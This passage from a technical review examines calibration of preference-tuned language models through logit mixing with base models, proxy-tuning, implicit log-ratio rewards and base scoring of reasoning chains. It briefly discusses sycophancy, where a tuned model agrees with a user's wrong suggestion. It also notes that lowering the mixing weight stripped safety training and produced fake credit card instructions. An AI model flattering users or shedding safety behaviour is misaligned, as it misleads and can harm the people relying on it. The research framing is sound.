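$$p_{\text{mix}}(y) \;\propto\; p(y)\left(\frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{p(y)}\right)^{\alpha} = p(y)\,e^{\alpha r(y)/\beta}.$$

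The same training with a penalty of $\beta/\alpha$ would therefore have produced the mixture. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling $\beta$ or halving every reward.

Suppose the base model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, only the second answer earns a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The last column shows the tuned model's probabilities at a temperature of 2.

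| Answer | Base ($\alpha = 0$) | $\alpha = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | Tuned ($\alpha = 1$) | Tuned, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The tuned model's most probable option is B. When $\alpha$ is below about 0.35 (half of $\ln 2$), the mixture's most probable option is A. Changing the temperature cannot produce this switch.

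Temperature scaling is a special case of mixing in which the base model is replaced by one that gives every option the same logit, and $\alpha$ is $1/T$. Raising the temperature moves the tuned model towards equal probabilities for all options, so C becomes more probable than in either model. With the actual base model, lowering $\alpha$ instead moves the tuned model towards the probabilities learned in pretraining, where C was already unlikely.

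### Scoring an answer or choosing one

The mixture can either score the tuned model's answer or determine which answer is given. If it determines the answer, $\alpha$ affects accuracy as well as confidence.

The 100-question example from the previous section shows what scoring could add.

| Questions | Tuned model's accuracy | Tuned confidence | Base confidence | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.34$, temperature 1.2 |
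|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 agreements | 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 30 disagreements | 60% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, the scores are still too high, but they separate the two groups, which a temperature alone can't do here. The base model's own scores separate them just as well, but are 20 points too low on the disagreements. Combining an $\alpha$ of 0.34 with a temperature of 1.2 matches both accuracies. Two adjustable numbers can easily fit only two groups, and the fit to real questions would be rougher.

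We can't choose $\alpha$ with the label-free approach of the previous section. The mixture closest to the base model is the base model itself, so the fit would always return an $\alpha$ of 0. With labelled questions, fitting $\alpha$ and a temperature together is almost as easy as fitting a temperature alone, because the log loss is convex in the weights given to the two models.

If the mixture chooses the answers in this example, they stay the same until $\alpha$ falls below about 0.16. The mixture then switches to the base model's choice on all 30 disagreements, and accuracy drops from 74% to 68%.

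### Why mixing token by token is only approximate

The reward argument applies to whole answers. Mixing whole answers exactly would require computing both models' probabilities for every possible answer and rescaling the mixed probabilities to sum to 1, which is impossible for free text. Software instead mixes the logits at each token and rescales the next-token probabilities.

The two procedures can give different results. Suppose both models are asked who wrote a certain novel. Each gives "Huxley" 0.5 and "George" 0.5 as the first token. After "George", the base model gives "Orwell" 0.9 and "Eliot" 0.1, while the tuned model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With $\alpha$ at 0.5:

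| Answer | Base | Tuned | Mixing whole answers | Mixing token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| George Orwell | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| George Eliot | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

A geometric average is low for any answer to which either model gives a low probability. Mixing whole answers therefore shifts probability from both "George" answers to "Huxley". Token-by-token mixing can't do this because the models' probabilities differ only after the first token, when the choice between "Huxley" and "George" is already fixed.

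The table also shows that a mixture isn't always less confident than the models in it. Mixing whole answers gives Huxley a probability of 0.63, although neither model gave it more than 0.50. The same can happen on multiple-choice questions with three or more options, when the models give similar probabilities to one option but differ on the others.

When each answer is a single option letter, the two procedures are identical. For longer answers, a user can still score a fixed answer by running both models over it and mixing their logits at each position. The user then has to combine several token probabilities into one number, which brings all the difficulties of base scoring.

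### What researchers built these mixtures for

The main schemes were designed for purposes other than calibration. *Decoding-time realignment* is a way to choose $\beta$. Developers normally have to train a separate model for each value they want to try. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that the ideal models for all values of $\beta$ are mixtures of the starting model and any one of the tuned models, so a developer can train once and vary $\alpha$ afterwards.

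They tested the token-by-token approximation on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one model with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and mixed the two models' logits to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01. For comparison, they also trained a separate model at each value. A large language model then compared the summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures' win rates were close to those of the retrained models, even when $\alpha$ was well above 1. Both sets of results showed that a penalty weaker than 0.1 would have been better.

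Setting $\alpha$ too low or too high can make a mixture's answers worse. A mixture based on Zephyr 7B gave instructions when asked how to make a fake credit card with an $\alpha$ of 0, a warning with an $\alpha$ of 1, and partly garbled text with an $\alpha$ of 10. The loss of safety training at low $\alpha$ matters only if the mixture writes the answer, because scoring doesn't change the tuned model's reply.

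Their starting model was usually the SFT model, not the pretrained base. Mixing with an SFT model reverses only the later reward training, but in several of the studies described earlier, much of the overconfidence was already present after SFT. Their method also works with a pretrained model. Mixing two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to imitate the mixture, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) looks for a way to build the adjustment into one model without retraining or imitation.

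*Emulated fine-tuning* uses the difference between the logits to study which abilities come from pretraining and which from post-training. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, combine models of two sizes:

$$z = z^{\text{base}}_{\text{large}} + \bigl(z^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{small}} - z^{\text{base}}_{\text{small}}\bigr).$$

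In one example, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model replies with a place, but the wrong one. The small base model spreads its probability over places and his year of birth. The difference between their logits favours places over years, and adding it to the large base model's logits produces the right city.

The researchers tested combining a large base model with a small model's tuning, using three model families and 256 prompts from each of two datasets, with GPT-4 rating the replies. The combination gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large tuned model offers over a small one. Taking the tuning from a larger model mainly improved how helpful the replies seemed. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of facts. On 100 replies, it agreed with human raters 61% of the time about whether there was any factual error. The researchers carefully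 checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

*Proxy-tuning* applies the same formula as a substitute for tuning a large model, which would take more compute. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the difference between the logits of Llama 2's tuned and base 7B models to steer the 70B base model.

| Test | 70B base | 70B base with 7B difference | 70B tuned |
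|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems, accuracy | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice, accuracy | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA, free text, share of true answers | 60.0% | 92.3% | 85.8% |

"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" reports that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the base and tuned 70B models across five measures. But it closed only 53% of the gap on the word problems, while on free-text TruthfulQA it did better than tuning the 70B model directly.

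Using the 13B model, they also examined which tokens the difference affected most. In the word problems, it raised the probability of tokens on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, by 0.131 on average, compared with 0.056 for tokens on the right, where it states the result. On TruthfulQA, the words that gained most came from phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". So the difference seems to carry more information about how to approach and phrase an answer than about facts. That would help explain why the base model remains useful for judging short factual answers, since tuning may not have changed the content of those answers much.

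Raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2 made the TruthfulQA answers steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4. At higher values the model declined to answer more often. A refusal can have a high probability without being a correct answer, which is a problem when using probabilities as confidence scores.

Proxy-tuning needs models with the same vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by mixing predictions for bytes instead of tokens. It adds the difference between the tuned and base versions of OLMo 2 1B to the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and the result beats both the Llama base model and the tuned OLMo 2 model.

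### Is a mixture better calibrated?

All these experiments measured accuracy, reward or raters' preferences. There seems to be no published study of the calibration of mixed logits, although one would be easy to run, because anyone who has fitted a temperature to a base model already has both models' logits for every option.

The closest evidence comes from mixing the two models' weights. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) merges a base model and its tuned version into one network, with a coefficient $\lambda$ that runs from 0 for the base model to 1 for the tuned one. The table shows two of the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

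| Test | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, merged | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, merged | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 46.5% | 51.0% | 50.7% | 0.074 | 0.198 |
| GPQA, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 31.5% | 33.0% | 29.1% | 0.065 | 0.320 |

On BBH, giving the base model a weight of only 0.1 removed more than half of the calibration error without reducing accuracy. The accuracy gains are less convincing. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so a lead of 1.5 points over the base model could easily be chance. The best $\lambda$ also differs between tests. Hu and colleagues report gains of more than 4 points over the tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and 27B on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, but tuning had lowered those models' accuracy by 2.6 and 1.6 points, so part of each gain only makes up for that loss.

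It isn't clear how far these results apply to logits. Averaging two models' weights doesn't average their logits, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, although the results are close when tuning has changed the weights little. Liu, Guo and colleagues tried both and found that mixing weights took less computation but performed worse. They didn't compare calibration, so mixed logits could be better or worse calibrated than a merged model. A lower ECE also doesn't show that merging separates right answers from wrong ones any better, since adjusting the temperature could lower ECE too.

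Moving towards the base model helps only if the base model is the better calibrated of the two. On MMLU it usually is, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in all six of their pairs. On another task the pattern was mixed. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) had models sort 500 user requests by intent, and the tuned version was better calibrated in three of eight pairs. The same models can even give opposite results on different tasks:

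| Model and task | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU-Pro | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, intent classification | 0.220 | 0.085 |

The intent labels were free text and the prompts contained no worked examples, so uncertainty about the format could have lowered the base models' probabilities, as it did in He and colleagues' experiments. If so, a mixture would contain part of that error, and the best $\alpha$ would depend on the prompt as well as the models.

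### The log-ratio as a score

The difference between the models can also serve as a score on its own. For a whole answer, it is the *log-ratio*, the log of the tuned model's probability minus the log of the base model's. At the ideal optimum it equals

$$\log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z,$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the tuned probabilities for that question sum to 1. The log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ is known as the *implicit reward*.

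Mitchell and colleagues point out that any tuned model can be described as the optimum for some reward, because one can define the reward as the log-ratio. The log-ratio therefore measures what tuning favoured, which is correctness only if the training rewarded correctness.

Even then, the log-ratio is a poor way to compare answers to different questions because of the term $\log Z$. In the three-answer example, the log-ratio of the rewarded answer is $\ln(0.76/0.30) \approx 0.93$. Suppose the base model already gives the rewarded answer to another question a probability of 0.9. With the same reward and $\beta$, its tuned probability is 0.985 and its log-ratio is only 0.09. Ranking by log-ratio would put the answer with a tuned probability of 0.76 above the one with 0.985. When two answers earn equal rewards, the log-ratio is lower for the one with the higher base probability, so ranking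 by it can work against the information that makes base scoring useful.

$\log Z$ is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels out and the log-ratio can at least rank those answers. It ranks them well if the model is trained for this. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, took eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems and marked each solution by its final answer. They trained a copy of the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B so that the copy's log-ratio against the original was higher for correct solutions. Summing the log-ratio over part of a solution then gives a score for each step. They call this score an *implicit process reward*, because nobody has to mark the individual steps.

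They tested it by generating 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 problems and keeping the one whose worst step scored highest. Averaged over three models that wrote the solutions, a single attempt was right 39.1% of the time, and choosing by the trained log-ratio raised this to 50.4%. Choosing by the original tuned model's log probabilities, with no reward training and no second model to subtract, already reached 45.8%. When the researchers left the original model out of both training and scoring, accuracy was 50.3%. The improvement over 45.8% therefore comes from the labels, and the subtraction adds almost nothing.

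This score is better at choosing between whole solutions than at finding mistakes in them. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tested an implicit process reward on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The standard procedure multiplies the log-ratio by $\beta$ and applies the logistic function to get a number between 0 and 1, so a log-ratio of zero becomes 0.5. Summing the log-ratio over the solution so far gave an average benchmark score of 23.8 out of 100, and using only the current step gave 25.4.

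The length of an answer also distorts its score. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so its size grows with length, and that wrong solutions to reasoning problems tend to be longer than right ones. The paper illustrates this with 32 solutions to a single competition problem, which is little evidence, but there is a general reason to expect the log-ratio to grow with length. When the tuned model writes a token, its expected log-ratio is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which is never negative. If that averages 0.05 per token, a solution of 200 tokens will score about 10 and one of 400 tokens about 20, whether or not they are right.

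At the optimum for a reward of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, all correct solutions to a problem would have the same log-ratio, and all wrong solutions would have a log-ratio $1/\beta$ lower, regardless of length. A log-ratio that depends on length is therefore a sign that training stopped short of the optimum or rewarded something besides correctness.

Yang and colleagues use the log-ratio of a single token instead of a sum. They pick a special token that the model never uses, look at its probability immediately after the solution ends, and train the tuned model so that the scaled log-ratio is close to 1 after correct solutions and 0 after wrong ones. The starting model gives this token a probability below $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion, and the logarithm of that probability hardly varies between solutions, so they replace it with a constant calculated once in advance.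 The score still has the form of a log-ratio, but its information about correctness comes only from the tuned model and the labelled solutions.

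## When does the base model's confidence track the tuned model's correctness?

All the methods described so far use a base model's probabilities to rate answers that the base model did not choose. A base model that is well calibrated on its own answers may be badly calibrated on another model's. Calibration depends on how the answers are chosen as well as on the probabilities assigned to them, so it can fail when a different model chooses the answers, even if every probability stays the same.

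### What the tuned model's choice adds

Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.3 to each of 1,000 candidate answers, all to different questions, and 300 of them are right. The base model is perfectly calibrated on these candidates. A tuned model then chooses some of them as its answers. How often it is right depends on which ones it chooses:

| Share of the 300 right candidates chosen | Share of the 700 wrong candidates chosen | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
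|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| 74% | 10% | 222 | 70 | 76% |
| 10% | 20% | 30 | 140 | 18% |

The base score of 0.3 is correct only in the first row, where the tuned model picks right and wrong candidates equally often. In general, if $s$ is the base score, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s, \text{chosen})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s, \text{chosen})} = \frac{P(\text{right} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} \times \frac{P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{right}, s)}{P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{wrong}, s)}.$$

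A calibrated base score carries over to the tuned model's answers only if the last factor is 1, which means that among answers with the same base score, the tuned model's choice is independent of correctness.

In the previous section's three-answer example, the base model gave answer B a probability of 0.3 and the tuned model gave it 0.76. The base model's figure is accurate only if the tuned model favours such answers equally often whether they are correct or incorrect. The tuned model's figure is accurate only if it favours them 7.4 times as often when they are correct. The reward multiplied B's odds by this same factor, $e^{r/\beta}$, so the tuned model's confidence is justified only if the reward was evidence of exactly that strength. If the true factor were 3.5, such answers would be correct 60% of the time, so 0.3 would be too low and 0.76 too high.

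The error of the base score at any value $v$ has two possible sources:

$$\bigl|P(\text{right} \mid v, \text{chosen}) - v\bigr| \le \bigl|P(\text{right} \mid v) - v\bigr| + \bigl|P(\text{right} \mid v, \text{chosen}) - P(\text{right} \mid v)\bigr|.$$

The first term is the base model's miscalibration on all candidates, and the second is the effect of the tuned model's choice. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* uses the same kind of bound for a different score, the rate at which a model's answers agree. The first term of that bound can be estimated without labels by sampling more answers, but for a base score, both terms depend on which answers are right.

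Even the first term is hard to find in published results, because most studies check calibration only on the base model's first choices. When the two models disagree, the tuned model's answer is one that the base model ranked second or lower. With three or more options, a base model could be perfectly calibrated on its first choices and still assign a probability of 0.3 to second choices that are right 10% of the time.

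Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' main MMLU measurements seem to cover first choices only, although they describe them as covering all four options, which would help here. They report a Brier score of 0.42 for the tuned Gemma 3 4B, which is right 58% of the time. A model with that accuracy could not score above 0.36 if the score were averaged over all four options.

### If tuning only sharpened the base model's preferences

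In the simplest case, the tuned model ranks answers in the same order as the base model but gives them more extreme probabilities. Both models then have the same first choice, so the tuned model's choice adds no information. If the base model is calibrated on its own answers, it is therefore also calibrated on the tuned model's answers.

The tuned model could give an answer a much higher probability than the base model does, even when the right confidence hasn't changed. If the base model gives four options probabilities of 0.3, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, and tuning has the same effect as dividing the temperature by about ten, the tuned model gives the first option 0.76, but the right confidence in that option is still 0.3.

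Kadavath and colleagues' early RLHF models seem to have been close to this case, since a single temperature adjustment largely corrected their calibration. Recent models are further from it because they often rank a different option first than their base models do. Such differences are harder to measure in free text because, as Tan and colleagues note, a base model and its tuned version very rarely produce identical tokens. One has to compare the meaning of the answers instead.

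### If tuning made the answers more accurate

When the tuned model corrects some of its base model's mistakes, its choice of an answer is evidence that the answer is correct, and the base model's confidence in that answer is too low. Luo and colleagues prove a version of this in Proposition 3.2 of their paper on DACA, a method that fits a temperature using only the questions on which the two models agree.

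Suppose the base model is calibrated and right 60% of the time, so its average confidence is 0.60. The tuned model is right 70% of the time. If we replace the tuned model's confidence on each question with the base model's, its average confidence is also 0.60, ten points below its accuracy. As long as the base model is calibrated, this shortfall always equals the tuned model's gain in accuracy.

Where the models agree, they are right or wrong together, so the whole gain comes from the questions on which they disagree. If $\pi$ is the share of such questions,

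$$\text{acc}_{\text{tuned}} - \text{acc}_{\text{base}} = \pi \,\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{dis}} - \text{acc}_{\text{base}}^{\text{dis}}\bigr),$$

where "dis" marks accuracy on the disagreements alone. Here is one way to reach 60% and 70% on 100 questions:

| | Questions | Base model right | Tuned model right | Base model's confidence in its own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 60 | 46 | 46 | 0.60 |
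| Disagreements | 40 | 14 | 24 | 0.60 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 70 | 0.60 |

The tuned model's advantage on the disagreements is 25 points, and $0.4 \times 25 = 10$.

The proposition as printed mistakenly counts $\pi$ twice, because it multiplies by $\pi$ but averages the difference in accuracy over all the unlabelled questions instead of over the disagreements. In the example it would give $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ points. Averaging over the disagreements only, or dropping the factor $\pi$, corrects the mistake.

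The proof also treats ECE as the difference between average confidence and average accuracy. Under the usual definition, which the paper gives elsewhere, gaps in opposite directions can't cancel, so the ten points are a minimum. Suppose the base model's confidence is 0.5 on half of the questions and 0.8 on the other half, and it is calibrated on both. If tuning raises accuracy on the first half to 70% and lowers it on the second to 60%, overall accuracy stays at 65%, so the corrected formula gives an ECE of zero when the actual ECE is 0.2.

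The proposition concerns the base model's confidence in *its own* choice, but base scoring uses the probability the base model assigns to the *tuned model's* choice, which is lower whenever the two models disagree. If that probability is 0.3 on the 40 disagreements in the table, the average base score is $(60 \times 0.6 + 40 \times 0.3)/100 = 0.48$, and the shortfall is 22 points instead of ten.

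The other consequence affects DACA, because agreement is also a way of selecting answers. A base model that is calibrated on all questions may not be calibrated on the ones where the two models agree. In the table, the base model is calibrated over all 100 questions, but on the agreements it is right 77% of the time while its confidence is still 0.60. An answer is more likely to be right when a second model also gives it, and the base model's probability doesn't reflect that agreement.

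In practice, tuning tends to raise accuracy by less than ten points. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' six pairs, the tuned model in its chat format was between 1.5 and 8.7 points more accurate than its base on MMLU, with an average of 4.8. A calibrated base model's confidence would therefore usually understate the tuned model's accuracy by about that much. The tuned models' own probabilities were much further off, with ECEs of 11 to 42 points.

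The test set may have been very small, which would make the individual gains imprecise. All twelve accuracies for the Llama and Qwen models match a whole number of correct answers out of 285, the size of MMLU's development split. If that split was the test set, the smallest gains amount to four or five more correct answers.

Tuning can also lower accuracy, as it did for two Gemma 3 models on MMLU-Pro in Hu and colleagues' experiments. In that case, copying a calibrated base model's confidence leaves the tuned model overconfident rather than underconfident.

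Tan and colleagues' results for base scoring are a more direct test, since they compare base scores with the correctness of the tuned model's answers. The average ECE on MMLU was only 0.041, and ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. So if the models disagreed on a fifth of the questions and the base model's confidence matched accuracy on the rest, its average confidence on the disputed answers differed from accuracy by at most about 20 percentage points. The tuned model's choice could therefore have a fairly large effect even though the overall calibration is good.

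The base score seems to be too high on free-text questions, and gains in accuracy can't explain that. Either averaging over predictable tokens inflated the scores or the base model shared many of the tuned model's errors.

### If tuning favoured pleasing answers

Preference tuning rewards answers that raters like, which may include answers that agree with their opinions. This can lead to *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For example, a user might ask, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, isn't it?" and the tuned model might agree. If the base model gives Sydney a probability of 0.3 and Canberra 0.65, Sydney's low probability is a useful warning that the tuned model's answer may be wrong.

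It doesn't follow that 0.3 is too high. That depends on how users' suggestions relate to the truth:

- If users suggest right and wrong answers equally often among those with a base score of 0.3, the tuned model's agreement adds no information and 0.3 is exactly right.
- If users are more often right than that, agreeing with them raises accuracy, and 0.3 is too low.
- If users mostly mention an answer when they have fallen for a popular mistake, accuracy is below 0.3, as in the last row of the first table.

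Even in the last of these situations, 0.3 is much closer to the truth than the tuned model's 0.76.

The base model's input also includes the user's message. In ordinary text, people often confirm what someone has just suggested, so a base model given the suggestion may assign Sydney a high probability too. To get the warning, we should remove the user's opinion and score the answer given only the question. Comparing the scores with and without the opinion would also show how much the suggestion raises the base model's probability for the answer.

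Leng and colleagues found that preference rewards are biased towards confident wording, so these rewards can favour worse answers. This finding does not show how a base model would score agreeable mistakes.

The ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found suggests that a tuned model doesn't become more confident in an answer just because it came from the user. They did not test whether a user's stated opinion changes which answer the model gives, which is how sycophancy would do harm.

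A direct test would be to ask the tuned model each question with and without a wrong suggestion, keep the cases in which it switches to the suggested answer, and score both answers with the base model.

When an answer has a base score of 0.3 and a tuned probability of 0.76, tuning may have corrected the base model's mistake, or it may have favored a wrong answer because it is pleasing. Users need labels or some knowledge of what the training rewarded to tell which happened. A low base score is therefore a better reason to check an answer than to reject it.

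### If both models share a false belief

A base model's probabilities can't reveal a mistake that the base model would also make. If both models learned from the same pretraining data that a popular myth is true, the base model might assign the myth a probability of 0.9 and the tuned model 0.98.

Errors that both models make don't necessarily mean that the base model is miscalibrated. Of 100 answers with a base score of 0.9, ten should be wrong, and the tuned model may well repeat all ten. The score can't show which ten they are. Calibration fails when these errors are unusually frequent among the questions a user asks, such as questions about common misconceptions.

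The most relevant evidence comes from *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of errors that a model repeats every time. The researchers took a model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they called the answer a *self-consistent error*. (Hexiang Tan also led the work on BaseCal.)

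They counted these errors in nine tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Other errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a greater share of larger models' mistakes.

The researchers then tested how well various scores separate each type of error from correct answers. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and both datasets.

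| Score | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |

Part of this drop follows from the definition. The researchers selected errors where the samples did not differ in meaning, so semantic entropy can hardly detect them. The selection also makes the tuned model's token probabilities less useful, since an answer that a model always gives usually has a high probability. A base model's probabilities would not necessarily have this problem, because the selection uses only the tuned model's samples.

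Whether the base model would do better depends on where the tuned model's self-consistent errors come from. Tan, Sun and colleagues suggest two possible causes, misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training, and leave the question open. The base model probably shares errors that come from pretraining, but it may give a low score to those that come from tuning. Scoring the errors with the tuned model's base would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

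Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This suggests that most of these errors don't reflect beliefs common to all language models. But Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large and probably just knows more of the answers. A tuned model and its base have the same size and pretraining, so their errors are likely to overlap much more.

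The researchers also trained small classifiers, or *probes*, to detect Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from a model's hidden states. A probe on Qwen2.5 7B's own states had an AUROC of 0.825. Probes on other models' states, computed from the same answers, had AUROCs of 0.813 for both Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, 0.869 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.874 for Llama 3.1 70B. The other model's size evidently mattered more than its family. This is discouraging for using a base model of the same size as the tuned one, but the probes needed labelled answers and used hidden states, so the result may not apply to token probabilities.

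### A check with a few hundred labelled answers

A user can find out which of these situations applies by marking a sample of the tuned model's answers.

1. Draw about 400 questions at random from those the system actually receives. Selecting only confident or interesting answers would change the result.
2. Let the tuned model answer them, and mark each answer right or wrong without looking at any confidence score.
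3. Record the base score and the tuned model's own confidence for each answer.
4. Record whether the base model agrees. On multiple-choice questions, compare the top options. On free-text questions, let the base model answer too and judge whether the two answers mean the same.
5. Compare the average base score with the accuracy, separately for the agreements and the disagreements.

The results suggest different explanations:

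| Base score on agreements | Base score on disagreements | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About right | Few disagreements to check | Tuning mostly sharpened the base model's preferences |
| About right or too low | Too low | Tuning made the answers more accurate |
| About right | About right or too high | Tuning changed answers for reasons other than correctness |
| Too high | Any | Shared false beliefs, or predictable tokens that inflate the average |

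Suppose the models agree on 280 of the 400 questions, with an average base score of 0.80 and an accuracy of 80%. On the other 120, the average base score is 0.40 and the accuracy is 60%. The 95% margin of error on an accuracy is about $1.96\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of answers. This gives 5 points for the agreements and 9 for the disagreements. The 20-point gap on the disagreements is larger than the margin of error, so the base score is too low there. To measure that gap to within 5 points, the user would need about 370 disagreements, or over 1,200 questions.

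Averages can hide opposite errors, since tuning may have corrected mistakes on factual questions while making the model too agreeable when users state an opinion. If the sample is large enough, splitting the disagreements by topic and by whether the user suggested an answer helps. It also helps to compare agreements and disagreements that have similar base scores. If accuracy still differs between the two groups, agreement carries information that the base score lacks.

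Someone with 400 labelled answers could use them to fit a temperature. On MedMCQA, Luo and colleagues found almost no difference between a temperature fitted to plenty of labels and one fitted to the base model. Running the base model on every answer is therefore justified only if its score ranks answers better than the tuned model's own confidence does. The user can check this by computing the AUROC of both scores on the same 400 answers. Each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.05 at this sample size, so a small lead for the base score could easily be chance.

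## Why can base scoring fail on reasoning chains and long answers?

Most of the answers discussed so far are a single letter or a few words long, but reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Tan and colleagues say they haven't tested BaseCal on complex reasoning or long-form text. Zollo, Wang and Zemel tried base scoring on reasoning models in an appendix to *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, and it did badly.

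### The Qwen3 experiment

They used five tuned models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and 1,000 questions from each of five datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, PolyMath contains math problems in several languages, and the other three contain factual questions. The prompt told the models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a LaTeX box, which makes it easy to extract.

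The matching base model then gave each response an *answer score*, which leaves out the reasoning chain, and a *response score*, which includes it. Zollo and colleagues compared both with *sample agreement*, the share of 100 further responses that reach the same answer.

The base scores ranked answers no better than chance. Across the five models, the AUROC was 0.46 to 0.51 for the answer score and 0.34 to 0.43 for the response score, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for sample agreement. The table shows the results by dataset, averaged over the models.

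| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, answer score | ECE, response score | ECE, agreement | AUROC, answer score | AUROC, response score | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91% | 0.807 | 0.401 | 0.037 | 0.490 | 0.385 | 0.795 |
| PolyMath | 85% | 0.675 | 0.362 | 0.064 | 0.544 | 0.353 | 0.903 |
| SciQ | 61% | 0.608 | 0.245 | 0.168 | 0.397 | 0.418 | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 49% | 0.479 | 0.245 | 0.123 | 0.504 | 0.357 | 0.894 |
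| WebQuestions | 38% | 0.346 | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.429 | 0.718 |

The ECE in this table squares each bin's gap before averaging and then takes the square root. It is never smaller than the ordinary ECE on the same bins, so these figures aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking is backwards. The response score tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

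On WebQuestions, the response score had a lower ECE than sample agreement but ranked answers much worse. The low ECE is probably a coincidence. A constant confidence of 0.5 would have had an ECE of about 0.12 on WebQuestions and 0.41 on GSM8K, close to the response score's 0.14 and 0.40. The models answered only 21 to 46% of WebQuestions correctly, so a score near 0.5 can't be far from the accuracy of most of the models. On SciQ and TriviaQA, the response score did worse than a constant 0.5 would have.

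### What did the base model see?

Zollo and colleagues say only that they computed the answer score "without" the reasoning chain. They may have given the base model the question followed directly by the answer, or they may have given it the whole response and averaged only over the tokens in the box. Only in the second case would the answer's probabilities be conditioned on the worked solution.

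The numbers support the first. If every confidence were zero, the ECE would equal the accuracy, and the answer score's ECE is close to the accuracy on all three factual datasets. On SciQ, for example, the ECE is 0.608 and the accuracy is 61%, whereas confidences near 1 would give an ECE of about 0.39. So the base models seem to have given these answers almost no probability. A base model that had just read a chain ending in the same answer would have given that answer a high probability.

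It is unlikely that the base models could answer so few of the questions. Tan and colleagues found that on TriviaQA, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B gave its tuned version's answers scores that differed from accuracy by only about 11 points on average, but their prompt contained five examples of short answers. If the Qwen3 base models were given the same prompt as the tuned models, it included an instruction to reason step by step. A bare answer is an improbable continuation of such a prompt, even when the model can answer the question correctly.

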